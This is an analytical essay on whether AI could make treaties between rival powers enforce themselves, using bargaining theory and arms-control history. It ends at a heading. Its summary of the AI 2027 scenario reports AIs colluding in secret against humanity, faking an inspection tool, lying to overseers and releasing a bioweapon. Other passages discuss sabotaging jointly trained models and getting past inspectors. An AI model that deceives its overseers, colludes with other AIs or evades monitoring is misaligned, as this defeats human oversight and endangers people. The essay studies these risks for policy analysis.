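# Can AI Make Treaties Enforce Themselves? Verification, Commitment and Lasting Order After AGI

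## Why promises between rivals fail, and what would make them hold

No government stands above states to make them keep their treaties. Within a country, a person who breaks a contract can be taken to court, and the police can enforce the court's ruling. International courts and arbitrators exist too, but none has a force that can make a great power obey. Scholars of international relations call this condition anarchy, meaning only that states have no common authority above them.

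Some writers on artificial intelligence think that advanced AI could make promises between rivals hold. After AGI (artificial general intelligence, here AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work people do), machines might inspect a weapons site without revealing its secrets, prove to a rival what a piece of software will do, bind future governments, and punish cheating without waiting for anyone to decide. Rival powers could then settle into a post-AGI order, a lasting arrangement of power held together by treaties that work. Critics reply that treaties last only as long as interests and power support them, or that effective enforcement would mean watching everyone or locking the world order in place. Judging between these views requires knowing why promises between rivals fail, which political science explains fairly precisely.

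### The puzzle of war

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) asks why rivals fight when both know beforehand that war will destroy lives and wealth. They could agree in advance to whatever settlement the war would produce and avoid those losses.

Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. The stronger state has a 70 percent chance of winning a war, the winner would take everything, and fighting would cost each side 10. War is then worth 70 − 10 = 60 to the stronger state and 30 − 10 = 20 to the weaker. Both would do better with any split that gives the stronger state between 60 and 80. Fearon calls this the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two sides' costs of war. Anarchy means that nothing stops a state from attacking, but it doesn't by itself explain why a state would ever prefer war to a deal.

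Fearon found two good explanations. (He allowed for a third, that some prizes cannot be divided, but doubted that it mattered much. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and folded it into the second: two states could always draw lots for an indivisible prize at the same odds as a war, and the real trouble is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand it over.)

One explanation is private information. Suppose the weaker state has a better army than its rival realises and puts its own chance of winning at 60 percent. It now expects 50 from a war, while its rival, unaware of this, still expects 60. No division of 100 can give both sides that much. The weaker state can't easily solve this by telling its rival, because every state would like to look strong, which makes the claim unconvincing, and the evidence that would support it may also help the rival prepare.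 Fearon's example is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–5. Japan's leaders knew far more than Russia's about how well the Japanese army could fight, and Russia refused to compromise partly because it thought Japan too weak to attack. The Russians had no reason to believe Japan's own account of its forces, and explaining how it meant to win would have made winning harder.

Powell thinks scholars have relied too heavily on this explanation. If ignorance alone explained war, fighting should end once each side has learned the other's strength and resolve, but of 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, seventy lasted at least five years. The explanation fits the approach to war in 1939 even less well, because Britain became readier to fight as it grew surer that Hitler wanted more than it would give. Better information alone may therefore not bring peace.

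### A bargain that both sides want and neither can have

The other explanation is the commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because one of them will later gain by breaking it and cannot bind itself now to keep it. This can happen even when every side has complete information.

Take the same two states, but let the 100 come up for division every year, indefinitely. A war settles the matter for good and costs each side 10 a year from then on. The stronger state is in decline. It would win a war today with a probability of 70 percent, but from next year on with only 40 percent. The values of war, per year, look like this:

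| | War now | War after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Declining state | 70 − 10 = 60 | 40 − 10 = 30 |
| Rising state | 30 − 10 = 20 | 60 − 10 = 50 |

A permanent split of 70 to 30 in favour of the declining state would be better for both states than war now, and the rising state would sign it. But next year the rising state could get 50 by going to war, so it would no longer accept 30, and both governments know this today. The most it can credibly promise to leave its rival is 100 − 50 = 50. War now is worth 60 to the declining state, so it attacks while it still can.

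The rising state does have one more thing to offer, namely the whole 100 in the first year, before the shift. Whether that is enough depends on the discount factor, written δ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much a player values the next period relative to this one. With δ at 0.9, a gain next year counts for nine tenths of the same gain now. The decliner's best hope from peace, as a weighted yearly average, is

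100(1 − δ) + 50δ,

which comes to 55 when δ is 0.9, still short of 60. Peace can match war only if δ is 0.8 or lower. And this assumes a generous rival. In Fearon's own model the rising state later takes all it can and leaves the decliner with just its value for war, here 30. The decliner then attacks at any δ above about 0.57.

So patience makes things worse here, although people usually expect it to help in repeated dealings. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, based a laboratory experiment on a model of this kind. In the model, a greater chance of meeting again leads to less efficient outcomes when bargaining strength is shifting.

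Powell gives the general rule. Write M₁ for what the rising state could secure by fighting, M₂ for what the declining state could secure, and B for everything there is to divide. Bargaining must break down whenever

δM₁(next period) − M₁(now) > B − [M₁(now) + M₂(now)].

The left side measures how far power is about to shift, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. With the numbers above, the condition is 50δ − 20 > 100 − 80, which again gives δ > 0.8. The outcome depends on the size and speed of the shift. If the declining state's chances had fallen only to 55 percent and stayed there, its rival could have credibly promised it 65, and the two could have kept the peace.

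Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept later, and need not fear an attack. He thinks this partly explains German policy in 1914, though he does not think it produced the war on its own. Germany's leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia had no way to commit itself to pursuing a mild policy in the Balkans once it was stronger. He also mentions a solution that needs no outside enforcer. A rising state can give away or limit the sources of its new strength, as European powers did when they let rivals make compensating gains in territory. This only works if the state can hand over those sources or do without them.

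Two related problems matter for treaties. The first is that a concession can itself shift the balance of power. Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union in 1939 partly because it expected Stalin to use them to press for more. The second is that a surprise attack can offer such a large advantage that neither side can safely trust the other. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. The prospect of future dealings does not help here, because the victim may not survive to retaliate. In arms control the corresponding danger is breakout, a breach that gives the violator a decisive advantage before the others can respond.

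If one country gets far ahead in AI, the shift in power could be large and quick. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's two causes to a race for superintelligence and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war, mostly because of commitment problems. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could reassure its rivals if it were ahead. They call a commitment credible when adversaries believe that the state will uphold it, and they give two reasons why adversaries might not. First, a penalty that looks enormous today may look trivial to a country that AI has made vastly richer and stronger. Second, governments and the people in them change, so a sincere promise from one government is little evidence of what the next will do. But Patell and Guest also argue that rivals will be unsure whether AI can deliver such dominance, or for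 how long, and will need less reassurance as a result.

### Detecting, believing, punishing

Talk of "trust" between states conflates three tasks: detecting a breach (verification), making the promise believable before anyone has broken it, and imposing a penalty for a breach. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. In the example above, the declining state could clearly see its rival break the 70/30 deal, but this would not help it, because by then its best punishment is a war worth 30 to it.

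In arms control, the difficulty often starts with detecting violations. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) points out that arming, like war, is puzzling because an agreement could leave all sides better off. States spent $2.7 trillion on their militaries in 2016, about 2.2 percent of world output. The paper argues that agreements to limit arms are rare because inspection thorough enough to show compliance may also reveal secrets that help the inspecting side in a conflict.

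The Prisoner's Dilemma is game theory's standard model of the temptation to cheat. Suppose two states, A and B, have agreed not to arm, and each must choose whether to keep the agreement before seeing what the other does. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B keeps the agreement | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the agreement | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A arms | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

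Two rival states, A and B, have promised not to arm. Each gets 4 if it arms while the other complies, 3 if both comply, 1 if both arm, and 0 if it complies while the other arms. If B complies, A does better by arming (4 against 3). If B arms, A still does better by arming (1 against 0). The same goes for B, so both arm and get 1 instead of 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes this outcome as the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no player can gain by changing its own choice alone. Steady compliance is the best they can both do, because taking turns exploiting each other would average only 2 each.

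Cooperation is easier to sustain if the game is repeated, because a state that cheats today may lose the other's cooperation tomorrow. A family of results called the folk theorem gives the conditions under which patient players can keep cooperating. The mathematician John Nash noticed in the early 1950s that the discounting of future payoffs in such a game can be read as either a kind of interest rate or a fixed chance that each round is the last. Patience helps here, whereas it hurt the declining state, because both players keep their strength and can always retaliate.

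### Two meanings of "self-enforcing"

In *A theory of self-enforcing agreements*, Telser (1987) defines a self-enforcing agreement as one that stays in force only as long as each party thinks itself better off inside it than out. No third party decides whether a breach has occurred or what the penalty should be. Each side weighs what it would gain by cheating against what it would lose once the other found out and walked away. In game theory terms, keeping the agreement is an equilibrium. A ban on arms in the one-shot game above fails this test, since each side gains 1 by breaking it.

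The alternative is an enforcer, a body or machine that punishes breaches. *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* counts binding arbitration and international courts as enforcers, and argues that some agreements do best with outside coercion while others should rely mainly on self-enforcement.

People who say that AI could make treaties enforce themselves may mean either of two things. If AI makes inspection so good that no party gains by cheating, the treaty is self-enforcing in Telser's sense. If an AI system holds the power to punish and uses it, the system is a third-party enforcer, which raises the old questions of who controls the enforcer and what happens when it is wrong.

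*Treaty-Following AI* describes treaties "self-enforced" by each state's own AI agents, which carry out their government's instructions but refuse any that would breach a designated treaty. The scheme puts no judge over the state, but it also leaves the state's reasons to cheat unchanged. The restraint lasts only as long as the government cannot, or will not, replace its agents with more obedient ones. This makes the scheme a commitment device, something that makes a later choice impossible or unattractive enough for others to rely on the promise.

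The proposals for using AI to make treaties hold rely on four devices. Leak-free inspection would confirm that a state is complying and reveal nothing else of military use. Verifiable code would let a rival check what a state's AI systems will do and what they would refuse to do. Binding commitment would prevent a future government from making certain choices, even if it had grown stronger or its goals had changed. Automated enforcement would apply penalties when set conditions are met, without a new human decision.

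Inspection is meant to help detect violations, code and binding to make promises believable, and automatic penalties to punish violations, though a penalty that nobody can call off also makes a promise easier to believe. Each of the four is a lot to ask. Patell and Guest say it is extremely difficult for outsiders to check what American AI systems can or would do, because they would have to examine the systems they know about and also rule out the existence of others. They suggest, among other things, an automatic mechanism that would destroy or lock up key American assets if the United States struck first. They think it very unlikely that the country would agree to this today, and are far from sure that it should.

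## The case that advanced AI can make treaties binding

A declining state may attack a rising rival because the rival cannot credibly promise to stay generous once it is stronger. The danger of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one is known as the "Thucydides trap". *Freeing Thucydides*, a 2026 essay labelled "speculative", treats this trap as a commitment problem that AI could solve. It credits the idea to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher.

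According to the essay, competition for control of the future will probably end in one of two ways. AGI may speed up growth so much that one country outgrows the others and dominates them. If nobody can be sure of winning, everyone would do better to let AIs negotiate a settlement in which each side gives up its weapons and other means of coercion for the best terms it can get. Both routes lead to a singleton, a world order with one decision-making body at the top. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Bostrom includes arms races and a wasteful race to colonise space among the problems such an order could solve.

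### The missing enforcer

Contracts hold within a country because the state enforces them, and *Freeing Thucydides* points out that states have sometimes built such an authority over themselves. The American states handed control of military force to a federal government, and the members of the European Union gave up some sovereignty in exchange for enforced cooperation. The European example is weaker because the Union has no army to send against a member. But rival great powers have never had an institution they would all trust with enough force to bind them.

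The enforcer the essay envisions would detect and punish breaches. It would also check each side's secrets without revealing them, so it would address both of Fearon's causes of war. Before the 1904 war, for example, Japan could have shown its war plans to a machine that Russia also trusted, and the machine could have told Russia only how likely Japan was to win.

No human institution can guarantee how its future officials will behave. The essay argues that an AI in control of weapons could come with strong guarantees that it would follow a specific set of rules indefinitely. The 70/30 split between the declining and rising states could then last if the AI were strong enough to defeat any attempt to revise it, because nobody would have to trust the rising state's promise. This requires more of governments than treaty-following AI does, since they would hand their weapons to a system that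 none of them controls.

According to the essay, rivals could trust such a machine because advanced AIs could check one another in ways that governments cannot. They could inspect each other's weights, the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model responds. They could train a successor together, with each side watching what went into it. Or they could hold the weights in joint custody, so that neither side could alter them alone.

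These checks need not be perfect, because each side only has to prefer the deal to the alternative. Suppose the enforcer holds with probability p and otherwise fails at once, in which case the rising state leaves the declining state just 30. The declining state then expects 70p + 30(1 − p) from the deal, against 60 from war now, and should sign if p is at least 0.75. If failure meant its destruction, worth 0, p would have to be at least about 0.86. The required reliability might therefore be well short of certainty, but it depends on what happens to the declining state if the enforcer fails.

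The essay also suggests that political leaders would probably be willing to hand over control. It predicts that AI will already run much of the economy and the armed forces by then. AI systems that leaders already rely on would explain the deal to them, and the leaders' other options might be a pre-emptive war or falling hopelessly behind within months.

A comprehensive agreement could grow out of smaller ones, perhaps very fast, because anyone who can get acceptable terms would rather settle the balance of force permanently than leave it open to challenge. This step looks weaker than the others, because a state that expects to be much stronger in five years has a reason to wait unless its rivals can credibly threaten it in the meantime. The essay predicts such threats and acknowledges that the resulting division of power could be very unequal.

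### Two AIs build a third

In *trade or merge?*, a message to an internet mailing list, Dai (2008) suggested that AIs could bind themselves by building a new AI together. Dai compared two AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies can trade, which requires bargaining and enforcing contracts, or they can merge, which avoids that work but adds the problem that managers and employees don't always act in the owners' interest. AIs might avoid this problem by creating a third AI that pursues a weighted average of their goals, then transferring all their information and assets to it. Each would need to check the new AI only once, during construction, which Dai thought much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

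Tim Freeman, on the same mailing list, had a closely related scheme for proving what code an AI runs. An AI lets a rival watch the construction of its own replacement, gives the replacement everything it owns, and shuts down. If both AIs hand their resources to the same new machine, the result is a merger. (Program equilibrium, in which programs read one another before acting, reaches cooperation without merging anything.)

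One party might hand over its resources while the other doesn't. Forum discussions that followed proposed programming the new machine to handle this case. Suppose the two states in the Prisoner's Dilemma agree that the machine will keep the agreement on behalf of both if both transfer their resources, but will arm on behalf of the one that transfers if the other doesn't. When both transfer, each gets 3. If B holds back, the machine arms for A, and B can get no more than 1. Neither gains by holding back, and A loses nothing by going first, because the machine will do for A what A would have done for itself. The scheme assumes that everyone can see whether a transfer is complete. A state could defeat it by handing over every weapon its rival knew about and keeping a hidden arsenal.

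The weighted average also needs some care. Suppose the merged AI has 100 to divide and maximises

wx + (1 − w)(100 − x),

where x is the first party's share and w is the weight on its goals. If w is above one half, the first party gets everything, and if w is below one half, it gets nothing. No fixed weight makes the machine choose a 60/40 split. The parties can instead draw the weight by lot, with a 60 percent chance that the first party's goals count for everything, which on average is worth as much to each as a 60/40 split.

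Powell objected that the loser of such a lottery might refuse to hand over the prize. Here the loser has no means of refusing, because the machine already holds everything. This is partly why *Freeing Thucydides* does not see conflicting goals as much of an obstacle. It argues that even rivals with completely opposed aims would prefer a suitably weighted lottery to a costly fight. The exception is a party that values its rival's losses for their own sake, a case the essay calls contrived.

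In *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), Dai drew two conclusions that are less encouraging for people. First, AIs that can merge don't need laws to keep the peace among themselves, which undermines the economist Robin Hanson's hope that humans could live safely among far more capable machines if both relied on the same laws. Second, it seems that an AI that lets people correct it or shut it down could not merge with one that doesn't, or that allows it in a different way. A government that insists on being able to shut down its own AI may therefore be unable to offer its rival a binding merger.

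Dai noticed another difficulty in 2008. Minds that cannot merge might still rewrite themselves to share a goal, with a trusted third party checking that they had done so. Blocs could grow this way until only two remained, leaving no third party to check them. Two superpowers have this problem from the start.

### Union by treaty

Bostrom applied similar reasoning to treaties in a 2014 book on superintelligence. If several powers survive the arrival of machine intelligence, they could gain enormously by avoiding wars and arms races and by developing still more advanced AI without rushing. It has long been hard to agree on terms, check compliance and enforce it. Bostrom thought technology might make checking and enforcement much easier.

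Reliable lie detection is one of the book's examples. Inspectors could ask senior officials whether they meant to keep a treaty and whether they knew of any violations. But a leader could order subordinates to cheat, tell them to hide it even from the leader, and then have the memory of the order erased. This might be even easier for AIs than for people. States could guard against it by having their officials tested regularly, but only if the tests start before anyone has had a chance to prepare a deception.

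Sometimes detecting a violation would be enough, because the injured party can withdraw from the treaty. Detection is not enough against breakout, because the violator would no longer care how the others responded. For such cases Bostrom proposed an independent agency with enough military strength to enforce the treaty against its own signatories. All the parties would oversee its design, so that each could be confident about the agency's goals. Bostrom accepted that such an agency would be a singleton, a "superintelligent Leviathan". But the parties that built it might be superintelligent themselves, which would give them a much better chance than people of building it safely.

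### Ways for machines to make promises

Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* is a wider survey from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies how conflict between AI systems might go badly wrong. It defines the ability to commit as the ability to make others' expectations of one's future behaviour match one's real intentions, and covers several ways in which AI systems might surpass people at this.

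| Approach | Why others would believe the promise | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Readable minds | Each system inspects the other's code and goals | Present methods produce opaque systems, and a system may have laid a trap before the inspection |
| Shared arbitrator | A far more capable system, which the parties build together, judges their intentions | It could cost more than the deals are worth |
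| Networks of trust | A system that both sides already trust vouches for each | It depends on accidents of design and history |
| Automatic mechanisms | A device simple enough to understand from outside reacts to set triggers | It cannot express complicated terms, and it can misfire |
| Delegation | A party sends an agent whose own goals favour keeping the deal | Others must still be able to check the agent's goals |
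| Reputation | A breach would cost the violator future deals | Honesty when little is at stake says little about behaviour when everything is |

Leskelä doubts that greater intelligence alone would let an arbitrator read the parties' minds. People are vastly more intelligent than the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, yet years of research have not fully explained how its nervous system produces its behaviour. An arbitrator would probably have to rely partly on a system's history and on small inconsistencies in its behaviour.

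The first AI systems to surpass people may therefore be poor at making credible promises, even if they are otherwise very capable. They might later redesign themselves to be easier for others to interpret, because a system that others can trust gets better deals. If so, there could be a dangerous period when AI has sped up shifts in power but has not yet made promises more reliable.

According to the survey, better commitment could help extortionists as well as peacemakers, since a threat is a kind of promise. But the survey also offers a reason for optimism. Many of these methods require the other side's cooperation, and the target of a threat has little reason to help verify it. The exception is the simple automatic device, which suits destructive threats better than complicated treaties.

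### A treaty between machines in AI 2027

The best-known depiction of a jointly built treaty AI is in *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario from April 2025 with two endings. It appears in the disastrous "race" ending, where a fictional American company called OpenBrain keeps using an AI, Agent-4, despite evidence that it doesn't share its makers' goals. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one aim is to make the world safe for Agent-4. The Chinese company DeepCent has an AI whose goals differ from both Agent-5's and its makers'. In 2028 the two AIs secretly agree to support each other's interests against humanity, while each urges its own country's military to arm against the other country.

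By 2029 both countries are heavily armed, and their AIs help them negotiate what looks like peace. The AIs jointly create a successor, Consensus-1, which is really a compromise between their own goals. In 2030 it releases a biological weapon that kills almost everyone.

The treaty works as a commitment device. The two AIs distrust each other and want different things, but they still reach a deal that lasts. This is possible because the scenario assumes that AI minds become readable, at least to other AIs. Agent-4 creates Agent-5 by untangling its own circuits and rewriting much of itself as code that is long and arcane but legible. People don't get the same access. Instead, Agent-5 gives them a fake inspection tool that passes every test they try, then falsely reports that Agent-5's thoughts are harmless.

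*AI 2027 Response* questions whether the AIs could make such a deal. A model's values may run through its whole architecture, with no part that could be extracted and put into a successor, and working out what those values are might take too long. The two AIs might then prefer to fight, or to sign a contract under which chance decides which of them is eliminated. That contract avoids the need to merge values, but it again raises Powell's question of what makes the loser accept the result.

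The dates in the scenario matter less than these assumptions. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* explains that 2027 was the team's most likely year for superhuman AI, but not its median forecast.

### What has to be true

The case first requires verification to outpace cheating. *Freeing Thucydides* concedes that reading a model's weights does not alone reveal how the model will behave, that someone could subtly sabotage a jointly trained successor, and that every method of verification itself needs verifying. It replies that hiding things on a large scale is hard, and guesses, without confidence, that sufficiently powerful AIs could manage the verification. Bostrom was less sure that inspection would outpace concealment, because AI also creates new ways to hide. Digital minds could encrypt their work and design a weapon with hardly any physical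 trace.

States also have to reach the deal in time. The essay acknowledges that faster change makes commitment problems worse, and that one country may gain a decisive lead while the others are still working out how to trust the machines. It does not say when such settlements would become possible, though it suggests that "a billion saintly human-level AIs might suffice". It predicts that rising stakes will push states towards negotiation. One reader replied that rising stakes could just as easily push states towards war, because the fear of losing everything becomes intolerable. The essay does not show that AI will improve coordination faster than it raises this danger.

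Governments must let their AIs bargain, and the AIs must actually represent them. Leaders who come to trust an AI because it already runs their armies are in the same position as the governments in *AI 2027*, whose trust was misplaced. The parties also have to agree on how to divide the gains from avoiding war, when many divisions would leave them all better off than fighting. Bostrom warned that an AI able to bind itself first might demand 99 percent of the gains and leave everyone else to accept the remainder or get nothing.

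Even if all this works, the settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties sign it. *Freeing Thucydides* warns that if AIs are loyal to leaders personally rather than to their countries, the leaders of the major powers could take everything from everyone else. The guarantee that makes the treaty believable would then also protect the theft, possibly forever.

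## The case that interests and power decide whether a treaty lasts

Sceptics of verification think that interests and power decide how long a treaty lasts, however good the inspectors are. On their view, states keep a treaty while it suits them and punish a violator only when they think it worth the trouble. AI could expose every violation without changing how states make either decision.

### What a caught cheater has to fear

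In early 1961 the debate about a nuclear test ban was mostly about how to detect secret tests. Fred Iklé, who later headed the US government's arms control agency, argued in his *Foreign Affairs* article "After Detection—What?" that even near-certain detection will not deter a government that thinks it can discourage, dodge or absorb the response.

A year earlier, Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, sorted possible responses into four kinds: a reaction by world opinion, a political reaction by the injured country, military steps to restore the situation that would have existed without the treaty, and steps that go further. He expected little from most of them, as Roberts (2001) recounts in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* People around the world soon forget a violation. The injured government may care more about its other policies than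 about a violation that has already succeeded. Rearming to catch up leaves the cheater no worse off than without a treaty, so cheating becomes a bet that Iklé summed up as "heads you lose, tails we're even". Only a harsher punishment would deter a determined cheater. The injured country must therefore show in advance that it will make a "double sacrifice" by paying more for defence and risking a more intense arms race.

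The payoffs in the Prisoner's Dilemma show how much depends on the response. A state there gains 1 by cheating unpunished (4 instead of 3) and loses 2 if the treaty collapses (1 instead of 3). Write q for the probability that others both detect the breach and respond to it. In a single round, cheating pays if

(1 − q) × 1 > q × 2,

which is true whenever q is below one third. Better inspection improves only the detection part of q. If inspectors catch every violation but other states respond to just one in four, q is 0.25 and cheating still pays. And some states barely value the treaty. If its collapse would cost a state only 0.1, q would have to be above 91 percent to deter it. An extra penalty of 2 would bring the required figure down to about 32 percent, but someone has to be willing to impose it.

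By 2001 governments had many more tools for dealing with violators, including sanctions and standing commissions, but Roberts found few cases in which a violator had returned to compliance without a change of regime. Part of the reason was that a breach rarely threatens everyone. Middle Eastern members of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty showed little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian members showed little interest in Iraq's.

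A government that discovers a breach sometimes prefers to hide it. *Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, which draws on declassified documents, finds that American leaders obscured nuclear violations when they thought the violator's progress was irreversible and would lead other states to cheat too. Otherwise they shared what they knew and organised a punishment. Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, adds an electoral motive, which is that no government wants to tell voters they have become less safe on its watch. An AI monitor that reported to all parties at once would make concealment harder. But if nobody punished the breach, the report would also show every other state that it could cheat without being punished.

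The record looks less bleak if hostile alliances and rearmament count as punishment. Blandford argues in a law review article that states have historically responded this way when another state broke a security commitment, because the breach made the violator look dangerous. This is evidence against Iklé's pessimism, but it fits the sceptics' broader view, since states have reason to ally against a dangerous neighbour with or without a treaty.

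Optimists would make the penalty automatic so that it doesn't depend on anyone's resolve. Dodge wants the US Congress to make each administration spell out in advance how it would respond to violations, but concedes that this could not bind later governments. A machine with its own means of punishment might bind them. Harding (2021), in *Bad Idea*, faults "deterrence by detection" because it lacks both the technical capability and a credible will to respond, and on the optimists' account AI would supply both. But a government that expects to be reluctant to punish a rival has much the same reasons to reject the machine, or to keep a way of stopping it. The best evidence here would be cases in which states arranged penalties in advance and then let them take effect despite real harm to themselves.

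### Possible when least needed

In *House of Cards* (1992), the strategist Colin Gray argued that the more motivated states are to fight each other, the less interest they have in limiting their weapons. Once relations improve, limits become easy to agree on but no longer matter much. Gray called this the arms control paradox and concluded that arms control "is either impossible or unimportant", as Payne (2020) explains in *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control*. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, gives the example of the United States, which neither wants nor needs arms control treaties with Britain or France.

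The National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that Payne co-founded, has since applied the argument to AI. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue that China and the United States have fundamentally opposed aims for the world order. They say China would join an agreement only if it expected an advantage over the United States. They want the United States to move as fast as possible and to deny its adversaries advanced chips and the tools for making them. Dodge and Trachtenberg both work at the institute, so the agreement among these writers is not independent support for Gray.

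A treaty can still be useful to rivals with opposed aims, because both may lose from an arms race. In *No Losers*, Perkovich uses a classic definition of arms control as military cooperation "between potential enemies". The two states in the Prisoner's Dilemma are rivals of this kind, and verification can help them.

Verification cannot help if one state prefers an arms race to mutual compliance. That state may expect to win the race, or need the weapons to take territory. Its payoffs are then swapped, so it gets 3 when both arm and 1 when both comply. Game theorists call this Deadlock. The state does better by arming even if inspectors see everything and its rival responds at once. Gray's conclusion therefore depends on hostile powers usually being in Deadlock, and hostility alone doesn't show that they are.

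States may also sign the same treaty for different reasons. *The Purposes of Arms Control* distinguishes three: disarmament, stability, and gaining an advantage over the other side. It argues that the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles served all three over its lifetime. Rivals can therefore agree without sharing a vision of peace, but if each side signed because it hoped to gain an advantage, the treaty may not last once one of them is proved wrong. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2022) notes that states have sometimes limited weapons by tacit agreement, without a signed treaty, but accepts that trust is hardest to find where arms control is most needed.

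Gray's paradox is also hard to test, because whenever a treaty works, a sceptic can say that relations must already have been good enough. A fair test would rate the rivals' hostility before the talks, using evidence other than the talks themselves, and then check whether better inspection made agreement more likely between equally hostile pairs. Uppsala University (2026) reports that nearly 40 percent of arms control agreements have no oversight and calls this a political choice. That figure suggests that technology is not the only obstacle, though some of those agreements may need no oversight because nobody has much reason to break them.

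### Why a leader would refuse

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare in advance any AI training run that used more than a set amount of computing power, and let each other monitor it. This would give each side warning without stopping either from developing AI. Daley thinks both could want such a deal if neither expected a small lead to become a lasting monopoly, and if an emergency effort to catch up would be worse for them than giving up secrecy. But Daley writes that verification "cannot manufacture a mutual interest in restraint where none exists", and a country that expects a durable lead has no reason to accept monitoring that would weaken that lead.

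Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100, losing it is worth nothing, and racing lowers each side's payoff by 10. A monitored agreement would give each side 50. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning expects 80 − 10 = 70 from the race, so it refuses the agreement. It would accept only if its chance of winning were below 60 percent.

Higher stakes put more pressure on states to negotiate, as optimists argue, only if leaders come to see the race itself as more dangerous relative to the prize. If the prize and the cost of racing both become ten times as large, the leader's cut-off is still 60 percent. If the cost is 30 instead of 10 while the prize stays the same, perhaps because of the risk of war or of losing control of the AI, the cut-off rises to 80 percent. A government that dreads defeat more than it desires victory would also settle sooner.

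The laggard could also offer better terms. It expects only 10 from racing, so both sides would prefer a 75/25 split in the leader's favour. But if the leader slows down first, the laggard can catch up and demand half. If the leader keeps going and promises to share later, nobody may be able to hold it to that promise once it has won. Monitoring would show that either side had broken the deal, but it wouldn't stop them from breaking it.

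Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would want limits on AI because it intends to cheat and because it is behind. Good inspection would weaken the first reason but not the second. But they also cite estimates that the West's hold on the key inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years. If American leaders came to see their lead as temporary, Daley's conditions for a deal might be met after all. Useful evidence would be how long AI leads last and whether a government that believes it is ahead ever accepts monitoring that could make it lose that lead.

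### Power that shifts too fast

The speed of AI progress makes such promises harder to keep. In the earlier example, the declining state's chance of winning a war fell from 70 to 40 percent in one year, and no credible offer could prevent war at a discount factor of 0.9. Now spread the same decline over six years, at five points a year. The declining state could keep the full 100 for six years and 50 a year after that, which averages

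100(1 − 0.9⁶) + 50 × 0.9⁶,

or about 73 a year. War now is worth only 60 to it, and the rising state would never gain by attacking early. A slow decline gives the two states time to compensate each other, and AI could take that time away.

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* puts the chance above 50 percent that a country would gain a decisive advantage over all others if it alone developed superintelligence. By definition, nobody could then make it honour its earlier treaties. Transparency might reduce the danger of war by giving rivals a more accurate picture of each other, but it could also frighten a country that learned how far behind it was.

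Building a verification system also takes time. Daley points out that scientists spent two decades preparing the monitoring system for the nuclear test ban. *Freeing Thucydides* considers states that could fall decisively behind within months, and relies on AIs to negotiate and check agreements at a similar pace. Researchers could partly assess whether AIs can do this by comparing how quickly a lead in AI turns into military power with how quickly rivals can build and test monitoring that both accept.

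One proposed remedy is a superintelligence that would refuse to help its own country overpower others. Rival countries would then have to trust the people who trained it and anyone able to retrain it.

### Who controls the enforcer?

The same difficulty applies to any enforcer strong enough to bind great powers. Someone has to build it, and someone may be able to update it or know how to disable it. Any of these people could decide which breaches it punishes. States would have to trust them instead of each other's promises, and no way of sharing control of the enforcer removes this problem.

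| Who can alter or stop the enforcer | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Any one signatory | A state that wants to cheat switches it off |
| All signatories acting together | A state that it attacks by mistake cannot stop it |
| A majority | The majority can turn it against the rest |
| Nobody | Errors in its rules or design become permanent |

A hidden instruction from its builders could defeat all four arrangements.

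The United Nations Security Council has a similar problem. Roberts describes it as the last resort, with the authority to use force, when states violate the main treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. But each of its five permanent members has a veto, so the Council cannot authorise force against any of them.

Optimists want AIs to inspect the enforcer, but someone must also check the inspectors. *Freeing Thucydides* replies that people have solved similar problems with much cruder tools, such as courts and well-designed treaties, without being able to read each other's minds.

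A state can reasonably accept an enforcer that might fail if the alternative is worse. The declining state in the earlier example needed an enforcer with at least a 75 percent chance of working, or about 86 percent if failure would destroy the state. Suppose the enforcer works only if its design, updates, hardware and off-switch are all sound, and each has an independent 95 percent chance of being sound. The chance that all four are sound is 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent. The state should therefore accept the enforcer unless failure would destroy the state.

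Overlapping checks can improve these odds. If two inspectors each catch 80 percent of sabotage attempts, and their mistakes are unrelated, only 4 percent of attempts get past both. But if they share the same blind spots, the second inspector adds little, and AIs trained with similar methods and data might well share them. An experiment could test this by having one team plant hidden behaviour in a jointly trained model, then counting how often several AI inspectors all miss it. The saboteurs would need to be as capable as the inspectors, as they would be in a contest between superpowers.

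Even with a reliable estimate of the remaining doubt, a government would still have to decide how much to accept. In early 1963, Daley recalls, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete ban on nuclear tests, while Washington asked for seven. Inspectors were needed because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each number was a political judgement about how much uncertainty to tolerate. The two governments never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

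## The case against perfect enforcement

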